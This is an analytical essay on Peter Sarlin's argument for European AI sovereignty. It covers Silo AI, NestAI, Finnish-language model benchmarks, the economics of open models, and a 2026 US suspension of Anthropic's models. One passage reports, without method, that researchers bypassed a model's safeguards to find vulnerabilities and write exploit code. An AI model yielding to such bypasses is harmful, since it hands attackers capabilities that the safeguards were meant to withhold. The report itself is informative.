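# Peter Sarlin's argument for European AI sovereignty

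## What Sarlin argues and how his position has developed

Peter Sarlin is a Finnish machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur who argues that Europe needs its own AI models, AI talent and technology companies. He and five partners founded his best-known company, the private AI lab Silo AI, in Helsinki in 2017, and the American chipmaker AMD bought it in 2024. Silo AI began as a research partner for large companies such as Rolls-Royce, Philips and Allianz. Sarlin said in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that the company took no venture capital and grew on its own earnings until 2022. It was profitable by 2019, according to GOLD magazine's *CEO Peter Sarlin on Silo AI's US$665m acquisition by AMD*, and its first outside investor was the Swedish private equity firm Altor. Silo AI had about 300 staff by 2024.

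Before Silo AI, Sarlin was an academic who moved from mathematical economics through statistics to machine learning and helped the European Central Bank build its first models for monitoring financial stability. Since the sale of Silo AI, he has started two more companies. He founded NestAI, a defence AI lab, in 2025 and is its executive chairman. He also co-founded QuTwo, which came out of his venture builder, PostScriptum. PostScriptum aims to foster European technological sovereignty, according to The Quantum Insider's *After $655 Million Exit, Silo AI Founder Leads Quantum Startup Launch* (2026). QuTwo sells software that sits between a company's existing systems and future quantum computers and decides where each job should run, according to The Next Web's *Peter Sarlin's Qutwo hits $380m valuation in an angel round* (2026). Tech.eu's *Peter Sarlin's AI startup Qutwo hits €325M valuation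 months after launch* (2026) reports that the company aims to be Europe's leading AI lab for the quantum era.

### Models and sovereignty

Most of what Sarlin says concerns foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers train these large AI models on broad data, and others can build many products on them. Some are closed, which means customers can use them only through the owner's service, and the owner can change or withdraw them. Others are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify the model on their own machines. Sarlin usually calls these open source. Companies often fine-tune a foundation model by training it further on examples from their own field.

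AI sovereignty is a region's ability to decide which AI it uses and on what terms. People disagree about what that requires. Some think European companies or governments must own the technology. Others think control is enough. A Finnish hospital that runs a downloaded American model on its own servers controls the model without owning it. The loosest definition requires only a choice of suppliers. A hospital that rents its AI from one American company but could switch to another next month meets only this definition.

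The political scientist Daniel Mügge has pointed out that the term is fuzzy and that people with quite different interests can all use it. Shao (2026), in *Europe faces four major challenges in pursuit of AI sovereignty*, reports from a conference in the Netherlands where Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, defined AI sovereignty as control over computing infrastructure and freedom to choose and combine technologies. Nigel Shadbolt, who advises the British government on science, defined it as "having the ability to make a choice." On these definitions, Europe can be sovereign while buying American chips. AMD sells such chips and so benefits from this view, but that does not make the definitions wrong, since few researchers think a region can make everything itself. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, treat the problem as how to balance autonomy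 and interdependence. A commentary from the Oxford Internet Institute calls full technological independence both impossible and undesirable, since even the United States depends on Taiwanese chips and Dutch machines for making them. It recommends that Europe seek enough leverage that others depend on it too, and that it not buy European products that are worse or less secure.

Sarlin asks for more than choice. His words are "independent," "own" and "control," and his case for them has four premises:

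1. A model's knowledge comes from its training data, so a model that suits Europeans has to learn from data that represent Europe's languages, people and organisations.
2. Companies and governments will put confidential data and critical work through these models, so they need models that they control themselves.
3. Most of the profit from AI goes to whoever controls the products and their users, so Europe will keep that profit only if European companies build the products.
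4. Talented researchers go where the most ambitious work is, so Europe will keep them only if it has such work and companies to do it in.

Therefore Europe needs its own foundation models, along with technology companies that build on them.

The conclusion goes further than the premises strictly support. An American company that trained on enough good Finnish text would satisfy the first, and an open-weight model from anywhere would largely satisfy the second. The third does depend on ownership, but mainly of products and customer relationships, and a company can build a European product on a foreign model. On talent, Sarlin is relaxed about who the employer is. He told The Innovator that many of the companies keeping researchers in Paris may be American-owned, but that these people go on to form companies like Mistral AI. A sceptic could therefore accept all four premises and still say that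 Europe should use the best open model available and spend its money on products. Sarlin could answer that nobody can count on a foreign company to release the next one, or to make it good at Finnish.

### From European languages to defence

Silo AI launched SiloGen, a generative AI subsidiary led by Sarlin, on 5 April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. Tech.eu covered the launch the same day in *Silo AI launches SiloGen to build Generative AI for Europe's digital sovereignty* (2023). In its announcement, Silo AI described a "continuously widening gap" to the leading American developers and called European language models imperative. Sarlin's short statement in the announcement already contained most of his argument. He called for independent foundation models "aligned with European values," training data representative of the region's citizens and organisations, and "sovereignty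 on how downstream applications and value creation eventually happen." Downstream applications are those that others build on top of a model. He also wanted companies to be able to fine-tune the models for their own fields.

That August SiloGen formed a consortium with TurkuNLP, a language-technology group at the University of Turku, to train a family of open models. Tech.eu's *A consortium by SiloGen and TurkuNLP develops Europe's largest open-source LLMs* (2023) reports that the consortium had access to about 15 million hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips used for training. In the University of Turku's announcement, Sarlin repeated his April statement almost phrase for phrase.

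Sarlin's ambition was broadest in January 2024, when Rumberg interviewed him for the Estonian startup festival sTARTUp Day in *Peter Sarlin from Silo AI on building a European AI flagship*. Silo AI had just released early versions of Poro, its first open model, and Sarlin said the goal was an open model that "covers all official European languages and reflects European values and culture." European companies would build on it, so the value would be created in Europe. When asked where investors should put their money, he advised caution about "pureplay AI companies" and preferred businesses that know one industry deeply and have a product that AI can improve. He also counted foundation models among the infrastructure worth backing, but his position later moved closer to his advice about products.

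Over the rest of 2024, the emphasis shifted towards applying AI and building technology companies. When it announced a partnership with the German developer Aleph Alpha in June, Silo AI (2024) wrote that organisations need more than frontier models to put AI to use. After Silo AI's sale to AMD that summer, Sarlin told Good News from Finland that Europe's competitiveness depends on its ability to "build and scale digital companies," not on research projects or regulatory frameworks. In November, he told GOLD magazine that without a sizeable technology sector, Europe will find it very hard to get the productivity gains from AI and keep the value in the region, because most of that value goes to those who control the end users and the products.

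By then his remedies were largely about business. He wanted a real single market, so that a startup in Cyprus or Finland could sell across the EU as easily as at home, and he signed a founders' petition for one. He also wanted "moonshots," his word for projects ambitious enough to attract the best people, and he expected private capital to follow them. AMD's *The AI Paradox*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of AMD Silo AI, calls for public and private money to go to such projects instead of being spread thinly across many small ones. He still talked about language too, describing Viking, Silo AI's open model for the Nordic languages, as a way to keep value in Europe and saying that the work on European language models would continue under AMD.

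Sarlin's company had called European language models imperative less than two years before his interview with The Innovator, which he gave around the start of February 2025 after an event in Davos. In the interview, the company's multilingual models came up only as part of its history. Asked whether the United States and China had already won, Sarlin answered that Europe is missing "scalable digital products and the tech companies that build and scale them." He expected more models specialised for particular industries, and foundation models for life sciences, materials science and robotics. He also said that Europe's competitiveness does not depend on "standalone AI development."

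Sarlin made the same argument at the DLD conference in Munich in January 2026. According to the organiser's summary, *Peter Sarlin*, he argued that Europe must move from using AI to building it in industries where it is already strong. He later extended the argument to defence. In July 2026, NestAI released its first military models, including one that runs drones and another that helps commanders plan and carry out whole missions. The release came weeks after a US government order suspended exports of the best models from the American developer Anthropic. In *Peter Sarlin's NestAI wants to help Europe reduce reliance on foreign models*, Sarlin told Nugent (2026) of "significant concern about owning and controlling the model layer in defence" and offered NestAI's models as the solution.

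Sarlin consistently calls for control over AI, but his account of who should have it has changed. In 2023 it was Europe as a whole. In early 2025 he spoke of client organisations developing AI "that they own and control." In 2026 it was states. He said in The Next Web's *Finland's NestAI is building the AI layer Europe's militaries want to own* (2026) that the ability to develop the systems further should stay "in the hands of the nations who operate the systems." The meaning of openness has changed too. Silo AI's language models were open because anyone could download them, while NestAI's platform is open in that its parts follow modular designs, so an army can avoid tying itself to one vendor. An army may well care more about this second kind of openness, but it does not help a Finnish software company looking for a model to build on.

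### Which models Europe needs

Sarlin has twice chosen not to have his companies compete directly with the American labs. GOLD magazine reports that Silo AI chose open models for specific industrial uses because taking on OpenAI with general-purpose models would have been, in the reporter's word, "unwise." In July 2026, Sarlin told Nugent of NestAI, "Our intent is not to compete with general purpose frontier models," naming Anthropic and OpenAI. Such models are the most capable of their time and are built for almost any task. He said NestAI would be competitive by being "domain specific," meaning that it would build for one field.

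This narrows the original claim, but less than it first appears, because Sarlin wanted models for particular fields from the beginning. In 2023, the plan was to make them by fine-tuning a general language model that Europeans had trained. That base model would have been useful to schools and law firms as well as factories. NestAI's base model is a military one. However good it is, schools and law firms still need a general model from someone else, and the premise about language and culture is mostly about users like them.

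Sarlin has not said that Europe should do without a general model, and he has had a leading role in OpenEuroLLM, a publicly funded project for open models in Europe's languages. But that public consortium now pursues the broad goal of 2023, while his own new companies pursue narrower goals that are easier to sell.

The narrower plan is also easier to defend. Nugent reports Sarlin's comparison with self-driving cars, which must cope with the same road in summer and winter. Changes on a battlefield are worse because an enemy makes them on purpose, and a bombardment can make a map useless. NestAI therefore pairs its base model with a platform for continuous adaptation, and it plans to keep improving the models with data from the armed forces that use them, which a general-purpose lab is unlikely to have. The models also have to run on affordable hardware in the drone itself, so NestAI will work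 with QuTwo, which, according to Sarlin, can compress large models without loss of performance. That advantage may not last, since the same method could presumably compress an American model as well. The approach depends on a specialised model continuing to beat a general one at the same job, which seems much more likely for a drone under jamming than for office work.

### Risk and regulation

Sarlin's statements on the dangers of AI date from 2024 and should be read as views about the models of that year. In January he told Rumberg that existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity, was not "a relevant discussion given the current state of technology," and added that nobody knows what later technology will be like. In November he was firmer. GOLD magazine paraphrases him as calling such talk premature because language models only learn to predict the next token (a word or piece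 of a word) and will not turn into "superhuman robots that take over the world." This reasoning is weak, because the task a model is trained on does not determine what it can do afterwards. Sarlin himself had told Rumberg that models develop broader capabilities as they learn to predict words. He did worry about people no longer being able to tell whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and thought this called for regulation. He prefers rules for particular industries and uses to general rules for AI, and he praised the EU's AI Act where it follows that approach. The Act's late addition on foundation models bothered him because it meant defining systems and methods that are very hard to define. Even so, he thought having a law in place would give companies the certainty they need to invest. By early 2025 he was asking for clear implementation of existing laws and simpler rules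 for growing companies. NestAI now builds its models for drone missions, which call for some of the strictest rules if strictness should depend on use.

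## Language and culture: evidence from model tests

Sarlin makes three separate claims about training data. The first is that chatbots trained mostly on North American English make people elsewhere drift towards North American conversational norms. The second is that a model's reasoning should come from data that represent the region. The third is that local firms need models that work well in small languages before they can build services. Meyer (2025), in *AI’s English focus puts many countries at a disadvantage*, quotes Sarlin calling this "first and foremost a commercial question" and asking whether companies have a model good enough in Albanian, Finnish or Swedish to build on.

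The commercial claim is the easiest to test, because a company that wants a customer-service bot in Finnish mainly needs to know how good a model's Finnish is.

### Why Finnish starts behind

Finnish has fewer than six million native speakers, and they have not written enough to train a large model. In 2023 and 2024, developers were training models on a trillion tokens or more. For Poro 34B, Silo AI and TurkuNLP gathered 32 billion tokens of Finnish, about 84% of it from web crawls. They left out two collections from the National Library of Finland because copyright prevented them from sharing the texts. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues, 2025), which Sarlin co-authored, explains that developers can train a model on the same text several times, but the benefit shrinks quickly after about four passes. TurkuNLP's earlier Finnish-only models, FinGPT,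 were trained on about eight passes through their text. The version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) scored below the version with 8 billion, which suggests that the larger one did not have enough text to learn from.

Tokenisation adds a second handicap. Before a model can process text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into units, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. The usual method of building this vocabulary starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while Finnish words stay split into several. Finnish words are also long because they often use endings where English uses separate words. For example, *talossanikin* means "in my house too."

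Luukkonen and colleagues measured the effect on the same set of sentences in both languages. The tokeniser of Llama 33B, an early model from Meta, used 3.14 tokens per Finnish word and 1.26 per English word. Poro's own tokeniser, built from equal samples of Finnish, English and computer code, used 1.38 per Finnish word. Comparing tokens per word overstates the problem somewhat, since Finnish needs fewer words to say the same thing. But if 750 Finnish words said the same as 1,000 English ones, Llama would still use about 2,360 tokens for the Finnish text, nearly twice the 1,260 for the English.

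More tokens mean more computing for every answer and less room for the user's documents. Poro was trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, which hold about 1,480 Finnish words with its own tokeniser and about 650 with Llama's.

### Poro 34B and Viking

Researchers used to worry that adding languages would make a model worse at each of them, a problem they called the curse of multilinguality. Poro's developers bet that a language with little available text would instead benefit. Much of what a model learns, such as facts, arithmetic or how to structure an explanation, is not tied to one language. A model could learn these from plentiful English text and use them in Finnish, provided it also learned how the two languages correspond.

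Poro's training data totaled a trillion tokens. About 54% were English, 32% were code and 13% were Finnish, and the Finnish text was used four times. The remaining 1% was English sentences paired with their Finnish translations, to help the model connect the two languages.

On FIN-bench, a set of Finnish tasks partly translated from English, Poro scored 66.3. The better FinGPT model scored 49.7, which Poro passed after a tenth of its own training. In English, Poro performed close to two similar-sized models trained almost entirely on English, but below Llama 33B. On a test of 100 fairly simple sentences, it roughly matched GPT-4 and Google Translate in translating from English to Finnish.

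Llama 33B scored 53.4 on FIN-bench, higher than the Finnish-only models, but its answers to open-ended questions were largely nonsense that only looked like Finnish. GPT-4 Turbo judged all the models' answers in pairs, and two native speakers, both co-authors of the paper, agreed with its verdicts about 90% of the time without knowing which model had written which answer. A Finnish company choosing among the open models in that comparison needed one trained on Finnish, so Sarlin's commercial claim was sound at the time.

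Luukkonen and colleagues lacked the resources to retrain Poro with one ingredient removed at a time, so nobody knows how much the code or the translation pairs contributed to its strong results. Poro was also more than twice the size of the largest FinGPT model, which may explain some of the gain. It still invented facts and ignored instructions too often for use in products. Silo AI's Nordic model, Viking, came in sizes of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, according to CSC's *How LLM models are trained on LUMI*.

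Poro is slightly at odds with the claim about representative data. It was the best Finnish model in its comparison, but more than half of its training data was English.

### Poro 2 and the case for a European base model

For the next generation of models, the company's researchers, by then working for AMD, stopped training from scratch. They made Poro 2 by further training the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on new text, according to *Continued Pretraining* (Zosa, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) and AMD's *Extending Context and Exploring Multilingual Reasoning with Poro 2 Long* (2026). The "Poro 2" in Rumberg's January 2024 interview with Sarlin must be something earlier, because Meta did not release Llama 3.1 until that July.

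The method takes much less computing power. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and Poro 2 needed only 165 billion tokens. By this estimate, the large version took about a third of the compute used for Poro 34B, and the small one about 4%. Poro 2's developers also tried several base models and found that a model's English ability before the extra training best predicted its Finnish ability afterward. Llama adapted better than models that were designed to be multilingual but were weaker in English.

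The main danger is that a model forgets old skills while it learns a new language. An early mix with 70% Finnish text lowered the small model's English scores by about ten points. The final mix of 30% Finnish, 30% English, 30% code and 10% mathematics raised the small model's average on Finnish tests from 39.2 to 50.0 and the large model's from 60.3 to 64.2. English scores held up well except on one mathematics test, where Zosa and colleagues report a fall from 78 to 55 for the small model. That loss may not be real, since the original Llama scored only 50 on the same test in AMD's later work.

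In open-ended Finnish conversation, with GPT-4o as the judge, the large Poro 2 model clearly beat Llama 3.3 70B, a newer version of the model it started from. The small Poro 2 tied with Llama 3.3 70B despite being about a ninth of its size. Training in Finnish therefore still helps, but Sarlin's former staff showed that it does not require a European base model.

Adapting a foreign model also has drawbacks that support Sarlin's argument. The large Poro 2 model's score on a standard coding test fell from 57 to 49. Its developers put this down to not knowing what Meta had trained Llama on, which made it hard to choose training data that would preserve the model's existing skills. A lab that had trained its own base model would have that information. Llama's licence also restricts what others may do with the adapted model, whereas the developers released Poro 34B under an open licence. Anyone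 who adapts foreign models also depends on the next foreign release, and AMD's extended version of Poro 2, released in August 2026, still starts from the two-year-old Llama 3.1.

However, a competitive base model requires a lot of compute. Pyysalo, who helped build both FinGPT and Poro, estimates in *Towards open foundation models for Europe* that the most ambitious European efforts at open models involve less than a tenth of the compute behind the largest Llama 3. If models adapt well to Finnish because their English is good, a European base model trained on a tenth of the compute could easily be a worse starting point than the American one it was supposed to replace.

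### European models against American and Chinese ones

EuroLLM-22B shows what a European model trained from scratch could do by early 2026. Universities and companies in Portugal, France, Britain and elsewhere trained it on about 4 trillion tokens to cover all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares it with other open models. The knowledge column below gives the average score across EU languages on a multiple-choice exam. The translation columns give scores from a program that compares each translation with a human reference.

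| Model | Made in | Knowledge | English to Finnish | English to Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | Europe | 65.6 | 93.1 | 81.4 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 61.7 | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | France | 76.0 | 90.1 | 71.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | United States | 75.8 | 93.0 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 79.9 | 91.7 | 76.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | China | 79.9 | 86.9 | 52.6 |

EuroLLM and Google's Gemma translate into Finnish about equally well, and neither produces the nonsense that Llama 33B did, at least in single sentences. On knowledge tests, EuroLLM's average score is at least ten points below that of every other model in the table except Apertus. That average excludes Finnish but includes Hungarian, a distant relative, in which EuroLLM scores 62.2 and Llama 3.3 scores 76.3. A Finnish company that needs a model to answer difficult questions as well as write correct sentences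 would be better off with a non-European model or one of Mistral's.

Mistral is a European company, and its model does about as well as Gemma on knowledge, but it does worse than EuroLLM at Finnish and much worse at Irish. The continent a model comes from is evidently a poor predictor of which languages it handles well.

EuroLLM's developers did not include the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in their comparison, though a Finnish company can also rent these. The foreign models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and the best closed models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, so EuroLLM's knowledge gap is probably larger than the table shows.

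European training helps most with the smallest languages. EuroLLM leads every other model in the table by more than four points in Irish, and it also leads in Maltese. Sarlin is right that general-purpose models leave a gap in these languages. But most speakers of Irish and Maltese also speak English, so a company has little to gain from serving them in their own language. The commercial argument is therefore weak for the languages with the greatest technical need, and the better argument is that citizens should be able to use public services in their own language.

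All these scores deserve some caution because many of the tests were originally American. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of tests for Icelandic, notes that EuroEval, a leaderboard for 18 European languages, relies partly on machine translations of English-language exams. When Bijl de Vroe, Stampoulidis and colleagues (2025) compared a machine-translated science exam in Finnish with a human translation, the scores were fairly close and larger models still beat smaller ones, but whether base models or their chat versions did better depended on the translation. Even a perfect translation of an American exam tests what American examiners chose to ask about, so it is of little use for judging whether a model understands Finland.

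### Reasoning in Finnish

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and according to AMD many of them do so only in English or Chinese. A Finnish doctor or engineer using one of these models has to check the steps in a foreign language. Hakala, Luoma and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Poro 2 to reason about mathematics in Finnish or English, depending on which the user writes in (*Enabling Language-specific Reasoning in Multilingual Models with Reinforcement Learning*).

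A model built on Llama 8B solved 95% of the problems in a standard test in Finnish and 97% in English. A DeepSeek model built on the same base solved 94% in English but only 35% in Finnish. A reasoning model from Mistral, which does not officially support Finnish, solved 66% in Finnish and sometimes switched to another language while reasoning.

Adding only English data did not close the gap between English and Finnish. When the researchers quadrupled the number of English examples and kept the Finnish ones fixed, scores on a harder competition test rose from 41% to 50% in English but stayed between 32% and 36% in Finnish. This is decent evidence that a model needs training data in the language it should reason in.

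This evidence is much weaker support for Sarlin's version, in which the data should represent the region. The Finnish examples came from an existing English collection, translated by DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. The researchers also had DeepSeek write solutions directly in Finnish, but these were worse. Another model solved 69.5% of the problems when it continued from them, compared with 87.75% when it continued from translated solutions. Mathematics is the subject where one would least expect a Finnish point of view to matter. A model that reasons about Finnish tenancy law or elder care may well need text by people who know Finland, but these experiments cannot show that.

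They also do not show whether the model works internally in English. The model could write a trace in Finnish while its computation still relies on patterns learned from English. That would be consistent with the finding that strong English predicts strong Finnish after adaptation. Only the written trace matters to a user who wants to check the steps, but tokenisation is still a handicap. The Finnish traces ran longer than the English ones, and many hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens before reaching an answer.

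### Whose manners and values

The claim that chatbots make conversational norms converge has the least evidence. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in the share of European text in their training data, ask each model questions from a values survey, and compare the answers with those of people in each country. The published tests of Poro and EuroLLM cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, translation and instruction following, so they provide little evidence on whether European text changes the values a model expresses.

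EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* comes somewhat closer. It ranks 17 models on respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of harmful actions. In its preliminary results from early 2026, American models took the first six places, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the top. A model evidently does not have to be European to do well on principles the EU values. But support for democracy is a broad value that many Americans share, and Sarlin worries about subtler things, such as how direct an answer is or how much small talk comes before it.

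Such habits may come from how developers train these chatbots. A base model only continues text. It learns to converse in a later stage, from example conversations and from judgements about which of two answers is better. For Poro 2, Zosa and colleagues used about 1.4 million examples at this stage. Of these, 650,000 were English prompts translated into Finnish, which Meta's Llama 3.3 answered in Finnish. Another 700,000 were in English, and Llama wrote most of those answers too. One collection of conversations from Finnish volunteers supplied 100 examples. The judgements were all in English, because adding Finnish translations had brought no improvement.

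Poro 2 produces good Finnish, but its training in how to hold a conversation came almost entirely from an American model. If Sarlin is right that norms are converging, Poro 2 may speed up the convergence, since Finns will find it more natural to use. EuroLLM has the same problem, even though Europeans trained its base model from scratch. Its developers took answers for its example conversations from models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, and kept the ones rated best by an automatic judge based on Google's Gemma.

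Later tuning therefore probably does more than the base model to set a chatbot's manners, though measuring how much more would require a controlled comparison. A system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, can change the tone further at almost no cost. If Europeans want chatbots that talk the way they do, the obvious first step is to pay people in each country to write and judge conversations. Developers could use these to tune any open model, including an American one.

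## Control and economic value: evidence from events and markets

A company that builds on someone else's AI model can lose access to it overnight. A foreign court can order the model's provider to hand over the company's data. The provider can also change the model in ways the company can neither inspect nor undo. Sarlin uses the word "control" to cover all three risks, but they have different remedies. Europeans had their first real experience of losing access in June 2026.

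### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

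The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The administration viewed the matter more seriously. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, spoke of a "cyber weapon."

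The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act by sending an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before, and the legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send a prompt and get an answer without receiving the model, and that the department had classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to Finns and Canadians too.

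The department lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after one company sued over them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos on 26 June, but its foreign users had to wait for further talks with the government. According to Noqta (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the controls could come back if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

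The EU's own cybersecurity agency was among those that lost access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that the EU had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not restore the service itself. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis argues that the cutoff was probably a security measure and certainly not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That is a fair reading, since Americans lost the models too. But a Finnish hospital that depends on a model has the same problem if it loses access, whatever the motive.

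The practical harm was probably modest, because the models were only three days old and customers could fall back on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or a rival's model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig saw the biggest risk for companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how badly a long cut-off would hurt Europe, but it does show that Washington can cut off access within hours. A second American supplier helps if the government restricts one company, but not if it restricts all of them.

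Nugent paraphrases Sarlin as saying that the events show how vital it is for Europe to own and control the models behind its military capabilities. The principle is sensible, but the suspension is poor evidence about drones, because Fable runs on remote servers that a drone under jamming could not reach. Mission planning is a closer parallel, since an army might well use a hosted American model for it. Sarlin sells the alternative, which is a reason to check his reading but not to dismiss it.

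### Data and changes to the model

Foreign access to data is an older problem. In 2013, American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and the case reached the Supreme Court. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires an American provider that receives a valid warrant to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Keeping data on a server in Helsinki therefore doesn't protect it if an American company runs the server, though the company can challenge the warrant in court.

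In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He added that no such transfer had ever happened. The legal exposure is therefore real, although there is no known harm in this case. How much that matters depends on the data, since a small risk is tolerable for a shop's customer emails but not for a defence ministry's plans.

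American cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services in Europe. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the European Commission believes these services remain subject to the "extraterritorial reach of third-country laws". The Commission has proposed four tiers of sovereignty for public bodies, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses.

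The problem is harder with AI than with ordinary storage. A company can encrypt its stored files and keep the key, but a hosted model normally has to process the text unencrypted to answer a question about it. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and a court could demand the data during that time.

Fable's return is also an example of an owner changing a closed model. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The service passes these to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells users when this happens. Still, a Finnish software company that had tested Fable on 10 June got a somewhat different product on 1 July and had no say in the change.

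### What a downloaded model secures

A sceptic can reply that none of this requires a European model. Once a company has downloaded an American or Chinese open-weight model, nobody else can switch it off or alter it, and the company's data stay on its own machines. American export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. But the company has to run the model on its own hardware or with a European provider, because renting it through an American cloud would bring back the risks to access and data.

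For present use, this objection is hard to answer.

Access to future versions is less secure, because a government could block their release against the developer's wishes. Rozenshtein calls a model's weights (its trained parameters) the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. Washington might therefore have firmer legal ground for restricting new weights before their release than it had for cutting off Fable, though developers would surely object on free-speech grounds. The Biden administration briefly put some model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

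Engineers who download a model also don't learn what data it was trained on. They can test its behaviour, but without the training data they will struggle to explain a bias or rule out a planted weakness. Poro 2's developers found it harder to preserve Llama's coding skills because they didn't know what data Llama had been trained on.

Being stuck with an old model matters more when the user has an opponent. A model that sorts invoices well today will sort them just as well in 2029, but one that defends a network falls behind as attackers get better models. *Europe 2031*, a scenario that a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published on 11 June 2026, describes such a case. In 2027, criminals use a powerful open model for a wave of ransomware, and organisations that had switched to weaker European providers end up paying the ransoms. The United States and China then ban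 open frontier models. The scenario is fictional, but fear of hacking was also behind the real order against Anthropic.

For most office work, then, a good foreign open-weight model gives Europeans the control that Sarlin wants. His remaining argument is for insurance in case the releases stop. Europe would need people who know how to train a model and the machines to do it on, but it would not have to match the American labs every year. A team could maintain the skill by training a decent model every year or two, as EuroLLM's developers arguably do already.

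### Who keeps the profit

Sarlin's economic argument starts with products. He told GOLD magazine that research does not usually create value through a new algorithm alone. Somebody has to apply the algorithm to a specific problem in a specific industry, "and that requires you to be part of a product."

He also believes that successful products get better as people use them, for instance because the company sees which answers users correct. The better product attracts more users, who improve it further. Sarlin sees this loop behind platform companies such as Spotify and Netflix, and says that AI is now central to it.

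If Sarlin is right, a lab needs customers as well as data, computing power and talent. Without customers it cannot start the loop, and a rival with a slightly worse model and a hundred million users may overtake it. This is why he emphasizes distribution so much, along with large software companies that already have the users.

Open models are part of Sarlin's argument because they let European companies build products without paying the owner of a closed model. Suppose a Finnish company sells a customer-service assistant for €100 a month, a figure invented for illustration.

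| Where the €100 goes | Closed American model | Open model, American cloud | Open model, European cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee to the model's owner, including computing | €30 | €0 | €0 |
| Cloud provider | €0 | €18 | €18 |
| Engineers who run the model | €0 | €5 | €5 |
| Other staff and sales | €50 | €50 | €50 |
| Finnish company's profit | €20 | €27 | €27 |
| Total paid to American companies | €30 | €18 | €0 |

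The open model raises the Finnish company's profit by €7 and keeps more of the money in Europe, although a European cloud would spend part of its €18 on American chips. But who sells the product matters more. Even with the closed model, €70 stays in Europe, whereas nearly all of the €100 could leave if an American company sold the assistant directly. The figures in the table would be the same whether the open model came from Finland, the United States or China.

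The owner of a closed model can also raise the price once customers depend on it. If the fee went from €30 to €45, the Finnish company's profit would drop from €20 to €5. A good open model limits such increases even for companies that never use it, because they could switch. This benefit lasts only as long as somebody keeps releasing good open models.

The feedback loop works poorly for Sarlin's own open models, because when people download a model and run it themselves, its developer does not see what they ask or which answers they reject. Poro and Viking could help other companies start a loop, but Silo AI could learn from use only through its own client projects. His argument about distribution therefore supports European products much more than European models. For example, Spotify, a Swedish company, rents its computing from Google but still controls its relationship with its listeners.

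### Computing power and investment

Models kept as insurance are of little use without machines to run them on. In a speech in Vienna on 14 September 2026, Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said that the United States hosts three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe 5%. *Europe 2031* gives the American share as 80%. Lagarde also counted 59 notable AI models from the United States in the previous year, 35 from China and one each from France and the UK (Stan 2026, in *Lagarde*). She put Europe's data-centre gap over the next ten years at up to €600 billion.

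Her case for European AI is about bargaining power. She expects AI to be dispatching trains and clearing bank payments within a few years, so a country that could withdraw it would have leverage in talks on tariffs or digital taxes. Her remedy, as reported in InternetUA's *Європа стикається з безпрецедентним ризиком опинитися відрізаною від технологій ШІ* (2026), includes models that are good enough for most tasks and run on European infrastructure. That standard is far below the frontier, and a downloaded foreign model might meet it for a while. She also said rapid adoption could raise productivity by 4% over a decade, so waiting for European models to catch up would be expensive for companies.

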